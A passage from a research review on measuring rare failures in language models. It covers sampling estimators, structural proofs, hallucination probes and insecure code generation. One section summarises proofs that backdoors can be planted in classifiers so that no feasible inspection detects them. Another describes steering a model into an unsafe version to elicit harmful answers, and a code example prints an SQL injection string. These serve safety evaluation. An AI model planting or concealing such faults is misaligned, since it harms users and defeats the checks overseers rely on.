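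Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that works on internal activity. It starts with points that represent typical activity and scores each by how close the model is to giving the unwanted output. It discards the points below some level, copies the rest, and moves the copies at random while keeping them above that level. Then it raises the level and repeats. The estimate is the product of the shares of points that survive in each round. If a tenth of the points survive each of eight rounds, the estimate is one in 100 million.

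With *α* at 1.5, the new method beat all the others on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With *α* at 2, QLD beat the new method. QLD's estimates tend to be too high, especially for the rarest outputs, which is an advantage when underestimates are penalized more. The importance-sampling methods often failed to find any prompt that produced the rarest outputs, and so returned zero.

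The choice of method therefore depends partly on whether the developer worries more about estimates that are too high or too low. A developer checking for lethal doses might reasonably prefer estimates that are too high. But the new method doesn't produce prompts, and some of the internal activity it explores may not correspond to any possible prompt.

The comparison is also less reliable for the rarest outputs. An output with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so even the "true" rate has a standard error of about 48% of its value. Nobody knows whether the rankings would hold for large models, since all of these tests used models with at most four layers and prompts made of independently chosen tokens.

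### Steering a model into an unsafe version

Importance sampling has worked on much larger models for a different problem. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model would give a harmful answer if given it repeatedly.

They first showed that a single answer per request is weak evidence about rare failures. They sent five open models 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, with no jailbreaks. When they took one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

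Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues build an unsafe version of the model by steering it towards harmful answers. To keep this version close to the original, they can steer only the start of the answer or blend the two models' probabilities for each word-piece. They choose the settings on a small part of the dataset, then sample *k* answers *y* to a request *c* from the unsafe version *q* and calculate

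$$\hat P(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i \mid c)}{q(y_i \mid c)}\,h(y_i).$$

Here *p* is the original model, and *h* is 1 if a second language model judges the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 200 of 500 answers are harmful, and the harmful ones have an average weight *p*/*q* of 1/4,000. The estimate is then 0.4/4,000, or one in 10,000. At that rate, there is a 95% chance that 500 answers drawn by ordinary sampling would include no harmful ones.

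Angell and colleagues report that they could estimate failure rates of about one in 10,000 with 500 samples, and that their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The match is good evidence that the method works for more common failures, but much weaker evidence for the rarest. Ordinary sampling would find only one harmful answer on average at a rate of one in 10,000, and the researchers left out requests for which it found none. Some of their estimates are far lower, such as five in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4, and 10,000 samples can't confirm a rate that low.

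The formula gives the right answer on average, but a particular run can be badly wrong. If the original model can fail in a way that the unsafe version almost never does, 500 samples will usually miss that failure and the estimate will be too low.

The method also worked for hallucination. On 20 leading questions put to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. The gain was larger for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, because sycophantic answers were rarer. The researchers chose leading questions because ordinary questions would rarely produce either failure, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary use.

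A developer could use this method to learn that a particular question about ibuprofen gets a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. The method estimates how often rare outputs occur for a query the developer already has, but it doesn't find queries that nobody has tested.

Angell and colleagues' results show how much this matters. They had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 non-adversarial ways each. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance of a harmful answer to "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" was about one in eight million. With the wording "leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", it was 28%.

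The researchers then used estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70%. The forecasts were close, but the researchers had split the requests at random, so most of the other 70% were probably rewordings of requests in the first group. Forecasting these is much easier than predicting how a model will respond to a new topic or an unknown trigger.

### Deducing a failure rate from structure

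ARC's longer-term aim is to work out a failure rate from the structure of the model. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the simple example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold for a model's output. Each holds for one prompt in a million, and someone who understands the model knows that they are independent, so the chance of all three is 10<sup>−18</sup>. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million prompts, whereas waiting to see all three conditions hold together would take about 10<sup>18</sup>. QLD relies on the same kind of multiplication, but it only assumes independence.

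ARC's *matching sampling principle* is a conjecture that something similar is possible for every neural network. It holds that each network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that would allow an algorithm to estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling does. If sampling would use 1/*ε*² inputs, the algorithm must run in about the same time and satisfy

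$$(\text{estimate} - \mathbb{E}[M(x)])^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}[M(x)].$$

If *M* includes the check for failure, its average output is the failure rate. In the full version, the algorithm has to meet this standard on average over many related questions about the same network, because with only one question the explanation could contain the answer.

The algorithm must also be *mechanistic*, which ARC describes as deducing the average from the network's structure. Suppose the explanation implies an average of zero, but the network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs the algorithm tries. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic algorithm would include those hundred outputs in its average but still use zero for the remaining inputs, because the explanation gives no structural reason to expect the same output from them. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the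 principle is not yet a precise mathematical statement.

The principle rests on the idea that a large enough departure from what simple reasoning predicts must have a cause. Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. Simple reasoning predicts that it outputs 1 for half of all inputs, but it actually does so for 49%. That gap is too big to be chance, yet detecting it by sampling would take about 10,000 inputs.

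One possible cause is that parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs and so become correlated. If the explanation includes this fact, the algorithm can calculate the effect. Another possible cause is that only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. If the explanation lists which bits matter, the algorithm can check every combination. ARC argues that if the algorithm still does worse than sampling, the explanation must be missing some of the structure.

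This intuition is plausible but unproven, and even if an explanation exists, it may be impossible to find. To address this, ARC proposes building the explanation while the model trains, using about as much computation as the training itself. ARC expects that an algorithm matching sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on trained networks, because they have so much structure.

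The explanation might be as large as the model and make no sense to a person, so a developer couldn't use it to learn why a dose is wrong. A developer could still make a map by using the algorithm to estimate the failure rate on narrower and narrower groups of prompts. However, under the principle, these estimates only have to be accurate on average, so the estimate for one medicine could be badly wrong.

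### What works for random networks

ARC now has a proof for one simple case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The networks are untrained, with random weights, and their inputs are random numbers drawn from a bell curve.

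The algorithm describes the activity in each layer by its *cumulants*. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the input and uses the weights to calculate those of each layer in turn, ending with the average output, without ever running an input through the network.

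For a network with *n* neurons per layer, the running times needed to reach a squared error of order *ε*² are

$$\text{sampling: } O\!\left(\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right), \qquad \text{cumulants: } O\!\left(\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

The advantage therefore grows with the network's width. The proof applies to networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions (the functions each neuron applies to its input), and only when *ε*² is at most of order 1/*n*².

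In experiments on networks with 256 neurons per layer, the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the algorithm did worse than sampling.

Wu and colleagues also tested rare events, by estimating how often a neuron's value would exceed a high threshold. They compared the algorithm with sampling 5,695 inputs, which takes about the same amount of computation. The algorithm's error stayed below 30% for events as rare as one in 570,000, which a sample of that size would almost always miss. It outperformed the other methods they tried until the events were nearly a hundred times rarer than that.

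These networks are very different from a trained language model. Training gives the weights structure that the algorithm doesn't account for, and Wu and colleagues think an estimator for trained networks would probably need a record of the training. In a small test, they used the algorithm to train one tiny network to imitate another, which was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the weights stopped being random.

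The inputs are another obstacle, because nobody has a simple formula for the distribution of questions people ask about medicines, as they do for a bell curve. In 2025, ARC also reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. These networks are closer to real models but still have far less learned structure than a transformer.

### Proofs that cover every input

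The methods described so far estimate a failure rate, whereas a proof could guarantee that a model fails on no more than a certain share of all possible inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved such guarantees for small transformers trained to output the largest of *K* numbers.

The simplest proof is to try every input. For lists of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, that would take 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, runs. Lists of eight would take about 280 trillion.

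Understanding the mechanism can make the proof much shorter. Suppose the model pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof could check that the larger number gets more attention in each of the 64 × 64 pairs, and that the model copies each number correctly. It could then calculate the most that the rest of the model could interfere. If the correct answer leads by more than that amount, the model must be right, even on untested lists. This takes thousands of checks, compared with millions for brute force.

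Gross and colleagues wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and tested them on models from 151 random starting points, across four values of *K*. Shorter proofs seemed to require and provide more understanding of the mechanism. More faithful explanations gave accuracy guarantees closer to the model's true accuracy. Researchers can therefore use such proofs to test an explanation, since a vague or mistaken one won't support a short proof with a strong guarantee.

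The main difficulty was what Gross and colleagues call *structureless errors*, small leftover effects with no pattern that a proof can use. Suppose the correct answer leads by 5 points and ten leftover effects could each shift the result by up to 1 point. In practice they would mostly cancel out. But without more information about them, a proof has to cover the case where all ten count against the correct answer, a 10-point shift that would overturn it. Such errors build up from one step of the model to the next, so the problem is likely to be much worse in large models.

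A proof of this kind would rule out other mechanisms that could cause the failure, which is the hardest of the three claims a map has to support. It could also show developers where to test, by separating the inputs it covers from those it doesn't. But finding the largest number in a list has an exact definition of success. To prove that a chatbot never recommends a dangerous dose, someone would first have to define a dangerous dose for every patient and every way of wording an answer.

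### Planted faults that no feasible test can detect

Some faults would also escape any practical inspection, if some common assumptions in cryptography are correct. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for *backdoors* in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). A backdoor is a hidden fault that lets someone who knows its secret change a model's output by altering the input. Their results are about classifiers, which sort inputs into categories.

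The first result is about black-box testing. If secure digital signatures exist, a malicious developer can add a backdoor to any such model that nobody can detect, in any realistic amount of computing time, by sending the model inputs. Adding more test prompts therefore wouldn't help. The result is a strong argument for looking inside models, because it doesn't rule out finding the backdoor in the weights.

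The second result does rule that out for some models, those trained by certain methods that compute random functions of the input and learn only how to combine them. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a backdoor in such a model can be undetectable even to an inspector who has the architecture, all the weights and the training data. The attacker can use the prescribed training method and data and tamper only with the random numbers. This result also relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in any feasible time.

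So no fast method can reliably prove that honest models of this type have no backdoor. An inspector could use such a method to tell honest models from backdoored ones, which is infeasible by the theorem.

The theorem means that no general method of inspecting weights can be guaranteed to find every planted fault. It doesn't show that a fault can be hidden this well in a transformer from someone who has the weights, nor does it suggest that ordinary training produces such faults by accident. A wrong dose that comes from poor training data may therefore be much easier to trace.

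A record of how the model was made might help where the weights alone do not. Wu and colleagues expect that estimating the behaviour of a maliciously chosen network would require access to the process used to choose it. A developer who trains a model can keep such a record, but a company that downloads a model usually gets only the weights.

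## Laboratory studies of hallucination, including medical answers

Researchers mostly study hallucination by experiment rather than proof, looking inside trained models for the parts that determine whether a model answers a question or replies that it doesn't know. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the full study behind the Dallas and addition examples, gives the most detailed account. It examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

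### A default refusal, and what suppresses it

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no definite record of a sports figure with that name. When they gave it the same question as an unfinished sentence, outside the usual conversation format, it completed the sentence with "Pickleball". A model trained to continue text would probably guess like this, because such a sentence nearly always ends with a sport. Later training taught Claude to decline these questions in conversation, and the researchers looked for the circuit that makes it decline.

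Their method produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how features influence one another on a particular prompt. They trained a second network to imitate Claude's neurons using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each prompt, they added corrections for the imitation's errors and kept Claude's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words. They then calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the next word, dropped the weak connections, and grouped features with related meanings by hand. The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers tested it by changing the same features in Claude itself.

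The graph for the Batkin question contained a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in almost any conversation with a user switch this group on, so declining is the default. Features for unfamiliar names activate the group further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features become active and suppress the group, and Claude answers "Basketball".

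A hallucination can happen when this suppression occurs by mistake. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Claude declined when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. Karpathy's name was probably familiar enough to suppress the default, even though the model could not reliably recall what he had written.

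| Question about | Change to Claude's features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | "Known answer" turned up | Names an apparently random sport, such as chess |
| Batson's papers | "Known answer" turned up | Invents an answer |
| Karpathy's papers | "Known answer" turned far down | Eventually declines |
| Jordan's sport | "Known answer" turned down | Sometimes replies with words such as "Underspecified" |
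| Jordan's sport | "Unknown name" turned up | Still does not decline |

Most of these results fit the proposed circuit, but the last one does not. Lindsey and colleagues also generally had to push the features well beyond their normal levels to get an interesting effect, and they conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. An earlier study by Ferrando and colleagues used SAEs to find features for known and unknown entities in Gemma 2, so the basic pattern is not unique to Claude.

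### How much the tracing misses

Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The figure is rough and subjective, and they chose the prompts themselves, so it doesn't mean the method can explain a quarter of a model's hallucinations. The published examples are also all successes.

Each graph takes one to two hours, not counting follow-up experiments, so tracing every prompt in a 3,000-prompt test would take 3,000 to 6,000 hours, or roughly one and a half to three years of full-time work. Tracing is therefore better suited to explaining a few failures that sampling has already found.

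The researchers warn against relying on the method for safety audits, because it would very likely miss an important mechanism. To see how little a clean result would then prove, suppose that a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that tracing would reveal it a quarter of the time. If tracing finds nothing, the chance falls only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.75}{0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5} \approx 43\%.$$

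### When the signal to abstain comes too late

In the Karpathy example, the model seems to have mistaken a familiar name for a known answer. Models can also answer even when their internal activity contains signs that they shouldn't. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They mixed ordinary questions with unanswerable ones, including questions nobody can settle and questions about a text from which they had removed a document needed for the answer.

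Just before each model began its reply, the researchers took its scores for the possible first word-pieces and calculated a margin:

$$\Delta(x) = z_{\text{answer}}(x) - z_{\text{abstain}}(x).$$

Here *z*<sub>answer</sub> is the highest score for a word-piece that would begin an answer, and *z*<sub>abstain</sub> is the highest score for one that would begin an admission of ignorance. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25. Because the scores are logarithmic, the top-scoring word-piece for an answer was about 26 times (*e*<sup>3.25</sup>) as likely as the top-scoring one for abstaining.

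Margins tended to be lower on unanswerable questions. The margin detected these questions with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.91, depending on the model and the question set, so the models contained some information about which questions they couldn't answer. But the margin was still positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

Each component of a model adds its output to a running total, so the margin is a sum of contributions,

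$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_k v_k(x),$$

where *v*<sub>k</sub> is the contribution of component *k* and *κ* covers a few fixed terms. To find the components that mattered, Nguyen and colleagues gave each one a dial from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). They trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on the others. Then they added pressure to open every dial, and separately to close every dial, and kept the components that resisted. These made up about 5% of a typical model. Components that favour answering were concentrated in earlier layers. Those that favour abstaining mostly acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

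Strengthening the abstaining components up to threefold made the models answer fewer unanswerable questions (19.7%, down from 29.6%). But they also declined more answerable ones (41.5%, up from 32.0%), so there was almost no overall gain. A small classifier that used the circuit's contributions correctly sorted 81.4% of questions into answerable and unanswerable, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margins. A classifier that used an equal number of components from outside the circuit sorted only about 69% correctly, which is good evidence that the circuit contains useful information.

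The roles of the components are less clear. When the researchers removed the components that favour answering, the models became more likely to answer. Nguyen and colleagues think these components mainly help separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The study also leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, which include most of the dosing errors that would worry a developer.

### What the known-entity circuit would predict about doses

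There appears to be no published circuit study of how a language model arrives at a numeric dose. The following example illustrates what we would expect if the known-entity circuit worked the same way for medicines as for athletes and researchers.

Suppose a parent asks a model for a child's dose of three medicines. The first is invented, so its name doesn't suppress the model's default of declining to answer, and the model declines. The second is ibuprofen, whose name suppresses the default and whose dose the model has learned. The third is a medicine that adults often discuss but whose dose for children rarely appears in print. Its familiar name also suppresses the default, so the model guesses the dose.

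A developer could look for medicines of this last kind by measuring how strongly each of a thousand names activates the "known entity" features, then asking the model several times for each medicine's recommended dose per kilogram. The developer would test most heavily the medicines whose names activate the features strongly but whose doses are wrong or vary between answers. This would be better than choosing medicines at random if the circuit works the same way for medicines, but nobody seems to have tested whether it does.

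The circuit would not reveal an error in arithmetic or units. Suppose the correct dose is 10 mg per kilogram and the child weighs 40 pounds, or about 18 kg. The answer should be about 180 mg, but a model that reads the 40 as kilograms will give 400 mg. The model has the right medicine and the right dose per kilogram, so the "known answer" features should be active. Calculation also seems to rely on other circuits. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identifies separate circuits for different digit positions in a sum, so a model might get one digit wrong for reasons unrelated to the medicine's name.

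Models also made errors about familiar drugs in the dosing test by Kousar and colleagues, often approving forbidden doses of paracetamol and ibuprofen. The commit-abstain circuit might help explain some of the other errors in that test, such as firm answers to questions that left out the time of the last dose.

The closest experiments on doses test how models react to an amount that the user mentions. In 2026, Anthropic gave a model messages from a user who claimed to have taken Tylenol, changing only the dose. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, a direction in the model's activity associated with "afraid" became more active just before the reply, and one for "calm" became less active. *From Stories to Features* (2026) repeated the test on three open models, with 1,000 to 9,000 mg of Tylenol, 100 to 19,200 mg of ibuprofen and up to 900 ml of cough syrup. Activity along selected directions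 rose with the amount in all three models. The paper selected the directions that responded most strongly, so some increase was expected. More importantly, the user supplied the dose in both studies, and a model may represent 9,000 mg as dangerous without this affecting how it calculates a dose itself.

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude answered a question about medical diagnosis. They described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances. The graph showed features for pregnancy and blood pressure activating features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the prompt never used that word. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude suggested checking for decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem, another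 diagnosis represented in the graph.

In a second, less clear case, Claude sensibly suggested asking a tired, breathless man about chest pain, but the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether Claude was weighing one diagnosis against another. So a graph may not show whether the reasoning behind a good answer was sound.

### A few neurons that predict hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) claim in *H-Neurons* that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to reveal when it is about to hallucinate. If so, a developer wouldn't need to trace a circuit for every prompt. They asked models general-knowledge questions, sorted the answers into true and false, and measured each neuron's share of its layer's output while the model wrote the answer. They then trained a probe with a penalty that pushes most neurons' weights to zero. The neurons that kept a positive weight are the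 *H-neurons*. The study's percentages imply about 160 of them in Mistral-7B and around ten in Llama-3.1-8B.

Gao and colleagues then tried the probes on biomedical questions and on questions about things that don't exist, such as one asking who makes a made-up medicine. The table shows the accuracy of four of the six probes and that of probes built from the same number of random neurons.

| Model | Biomedical: H-neurons | Biomedical: random | Invented: H-neurons | Invented: random |
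|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75.5% | 59.4% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 72.0% | 61.8% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.0% | 52.9% | 43.1% | 50.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.3% | 66.9% | 96.7% | 69.6% |

The H-neurons usually did much better, although in Llama-3.1-8B they failed on invented things. A probe trained on trivia could therefore detect many errors on a subject it was not trained on.

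To test whether H-neurons affect the models' behavior, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, rely on misleading documents, abandon a correct answer when challenged and follow harmful instructions. They conclude that H-neurons reflect a general tendency to go along with the user. However, none of the four tests measured ordinary factual mistakes, such as giving a wrong dose in response to a neutral question.

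The probes also did worse when the type of task changed. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained such probes on six subjects, including law, finance and science but not medicine, in five models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject used for training and 0.563 on the others, only slightly better than guessing. They conclude that different subjects involve different neurons. But their tasks ranged from answering trivia to labelling the mood of financial news, so the change of task probably explains some of the drop. Gao and colleagues' trivia and biomedical questions were much more alike.

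### Two tests on medical models

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for H-neurons in three medical models and one general model. They used four question sets, two from medical exams and two about published biomedical research. Their probes used activity from a single layer around the start of the answer and had AUROCs from 0.77 to 0.86.

Random neurons did almost exactly as well. Carefully chosen neurons had an advantage only in sets of fewer than about 50, and by about 300 the two kinds of set performed equally well. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' results, since they compared very small sets, but it undermines the idea that only a few special neurons carry the signal. In Llama-3.1-8B, 500 neurons are only about 0.1% of the model's neurons, so a probe can use a tiny share of them even if thousands of others would do just as well.

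The headline scores may also overstate how well the probes work. Vankadaru and colleagues appear to have calculated them on all four sets together, although the sets' error rates differ widely. Meditron-7B, for example, got 74% of the American medical licensing questions wrong but only 5% of the questions in the larger research set. A detector that merely recognised exam questions would therefore score well. One can calculate how well from the study's counts, by scoring every answer with the error rate of its set.

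| Model | Probe, all sets | 500 random neurons, all sets | Knowing only which set a question came from | Probe, licensing exam only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, knowing the source of a question works nearly as well as reading the model's activity. Within the licensing exam, where the source doesn't help, their probes were only a little better than guessing. Differences between sources might also partly explain why random neurons did so well, since many neurons could presumably distinguish an exam question from one about a research paper. The result for Llama-3.1-8B is much more convincing. Its probe had an AUROC of at least 0.785 within each of the four sets, and on all the sets together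 it beat a detector based on the probability of the model's own words, which scored 0.76.

Even in Llama, a probe trained on one set of questions sometimes did poorly on another. The probe trained on the entrance exam had an AUROC of 0.76 on the licensing exam but 0.63 on the research questions that experts had labelled. Questions from parents differ from both. All four models are small and old by current standards, with 7 to 8 billion weights, so the study provides little evidence about the models that people now ask about medicines.

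Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested a newer medical model, MedGemma 4B, and the general model Gemma 3 4B. On biomedical questions, a probe using only seven neurons had an AUROC of 0.96 for MedGemma, and one using eight had an AUROC of 0.97 for Gemma.

These very high scores come from an easier test. The researchers asked each question ten times and kept only those the model got right every time or wrong every time. This excluded occasional errors that a developer also needs to catch, such as a wrong dose that the model gives only once in ten answers.

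Again, the chosen neurons were not unique. In Gemma, 19 of the 22 that the researchers examined were closely correlated with neurons the probe had left out. When many neurons carry the same information, the training penalty keeps one, partly arbitrarily, and drops the rest. Repeating the procedure on resampled data changed much of the selection. With a different penalty, which spreads weight across similar neurons, at most a quarter of the original neurons were among the top choices. So H-neurons can be used to detect hallucinations, but a list of them doesn't show where in the model a hallucination comes from.

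### Why reading an error doesn't correct it

Vankadaru and colleagues also tried to make the models more accurate by changing the activity that their probes had used. They steered the chosen neurons, the strongest overall pattern separating right answers from wrong ones, and the average difference in activity between right and wrong answers. Steering did not significantly outperform the controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Changing the chosen neurons shifted the outputs by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, and stronger steering didn't help.

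Some of those tests were too small to prove much because the model made few errors to correct, fewer than 50 in several cases. The exam sets, which also showed no benefit, are better evidence because they contained far more errors. The experiment covered only one kind of steering, in one layer at a time, so a method that changes several layers or a whole circuit might do better.

Cavus and colleagues found that switching off the H-neurons slightly lowered accuracy rather than raising it. Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, and MedGemma's on biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7%. Both drops were statistically significant, so the neurons have some effect, but it is far too small to be useful. Doubling the neurons' activity also lowered accuracy.

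These results don't contradict the experiments on Claude, because Lindsey and colleagues changed whether Claude would answer, whereas the medical studies measured whether a model answered correctly. Suppressing "known answer" features can turn an invented dose into a refusal, but it can't supply a dose that the model never learned. A refusal would often be good enough for a medical product, but the developer would still have to check how many correct answers were lost. When Nguyen and colleagues strengthened the abstaining components, the model lost correct answers as well as wrong ones.

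### What a detector's alarm is worth

A detector that can't correct errors may still help to find them, though most of its alarms are false when errors are rare, as in the earlier example of one wrong dose in a thousand. If a share *e* of answers is wrong, and the detector catches a share *c* of the wrong answers and raises false alarms on a share *a* of the right ones, then the share of alarms that are real is

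$$\frac{c\,e}{c\,e + a\,(1-e)}.$$

The table shows how a hypothetical detector would perform on 10,000 answers from each of two models. The detector catches 80% of errors and raises false alarms on 25% of correct answers. One model is wrong 20.8% of the time, as Llama-3.1-8B was in Vankadaru and colleagues' tests, and the other is wrong 1% of the time.

| | 20.8% of answers wrong | 1% of answers wrong |
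|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 2,080 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 1,664 | 80 |
| False alarms | 1,980 | 2,475 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 46% | 3% |
| Errors missed | 416 | 20 |

The first column is close to what the researchers measured. When they set the Llama probe to catch 80% of errors, 47% of its alarms were real. The second column shows the same detector with a more accurate model, where about 31 of every 32 alarms would be false. Users of an app that interrupted them with these warnings would soon learn to ignore them all.

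The detector is more useful for testing before release. At the 1% error rate, a pharmacist who checked only the flagged answers would find 80 errors in 2,555 answers. Finding 80 by checking at random would take about 8,000 answers. The detector would therefore save about two-thirds of the work if it performs as well on dosing questions as on the questions used to build it. The pharmacist would also need to check a random sample of the unflagged answers to estimate how many errors the detector had missed.

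Probes like Vankadaru and colleagues' can work before the model writes its answer, so a developer could rank a million dosing questions by risk and have the model answer only the riskiest. But a probe needs a prompt, so somebody still has to write the questions. If none of them mentions a second medicine, the ranking will leave out drug interactions and won't show that they are missing.

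## Laboratory studies of insecure code generation

Insecure code is easier to study than a wrong dose because software can check much of it. Researchers can have a model write the same function many times, use a static analyser (a program that looks for known weaknesses without running the code) to flag the vulnerable versions, and compare the model's internal activity on those with its activity on the safe ones. A safe and a vulnerable solution to the same task form a *contrastive pair*. Because the task is the same, differences in activity that recur across many pairs probably relate to security.

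### One weakness, step by step

Take the login page that pastes a visitor's text into a database query. In Python, the two versions might differ in a single line:

```python
# Vulnerable: joins the visitor's text to the query
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

# Safe: sends the visitor's text separately, as data
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
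```

If a visitor enters `' OR '1'='1` as a name, the first query matches every user, while the second searches for a user with that exact name and returns no match.

To find a *security direction*, a researcher feeds the model many such pairs, records its activity at one layer and subtracts the averages:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{safe}} - \bar{h}_{\text{vulnerable}}.$$

Anything the safe and vulnerable versions of the code share, such as the topic of databases, mostly cancels out. A probe trained on the same activity can separate safe code from vulnerable code, but it can't show what makes the model produce one rather than the other.

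To investigate the choice, the researcher can switch off individual *attention heads*, the parts of a layer that move information between words. The researcher gives the model both finished versions and calculates *L*, the average log-probability that the model assigns to each word-piece. The model's preference for the safe version, and the effect of a head on it, are

$$m = L(\text{safe}) - L(\text{vulnerable}), \qquad \Delta = m_{\text{head off}} - m_{\text{head on}}.$$

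Suppose *L* is −0.50 for the safe query and −0.60 for the vulnerable one, so *m* is 0.10. If switching off a head changes these values to −0.56 and −0.58, *m* falls to 0.02 and Δ is −0.08, which means the head was favouring the safe version.

The last step is to steer the model by adding a multiple of *v* to its activations as it writes, then check whether fewer login pages have the flaw and whether the pages still work. Both checks are necessary because an empty file would pass the first without being a working login page.

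*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this step with Llama 3.1. The researchers prompted the model with the beginning of a web app that records stock orders. The model joined the user's text to the query when they subtracted a security direction in one layer, and used placeholders like the question mark above when they added it.

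### The heads that read security and the heads that affect it

Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, searched a model for the parts that matter. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write ten solutions to each of a large set of Python tasks, and ten more with an added instruction to make the code insecure. A static analyser called CodeQL labelled the results. This produced 9,342 contrastive pairs for five weaknesses:

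- *path traversal*, which lets a user reach files outside the permitted folder
- *cross-site scripting*, which lets an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser
- *code injection*, which runs a user's text as code
- *improper certificate validation*, which accepts a connection without properly checking who is at the other end
- *unsafe deserialization*, which loads stored data in a way that can run code hidden in it

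SQL injection is not among them. In 4,260 of the pairs, both solutions came from the same ordinary prompt. Yan and Yao trained probes and calculated directions using only these pairs, so that a request for insecure code couldn't affect the result. They used the other 5,082 pairs only when testing heads.

The pairs were less closely matched than the SQL example. Depending on the weakness, only 6% to 9% differed by one small edit, and 22% to 50% were substantial rewrites. A direction calculated from them could therefore include differences in style.

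Probes on whole layers classified 71% to 87% of solutions correctly. The best layer was between the 9th and the 11th for four weaknesses and the last of the model's 32 layers for certificate validation. Accuracy varied much more for probes on single heads. Probes on 960 of the model's 1,024 heads reached 65% accuracy on certificate validation, but none did on path traversal.

For each weakness, Yan and Yao then took the 256 heads with the most accurate probes and switched them off one at a time. A head's rank by probe accuracy had almost no correlation with its effect on the model's preference (−0.07 to 0.02). The most influential head was never among the top 60, so a developer who inspected only the top 50 would have missed it for every weakness.

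The lack of correlation is less certain for the model as a whole. Testing only the top 256 heads narrows the range of probe accuracy, which can hide a relationship, and some of the other 768 heads may matter more. Switching off one head at a time also does not show how heads work together, so the result identifies places to intervene but not a circuit.

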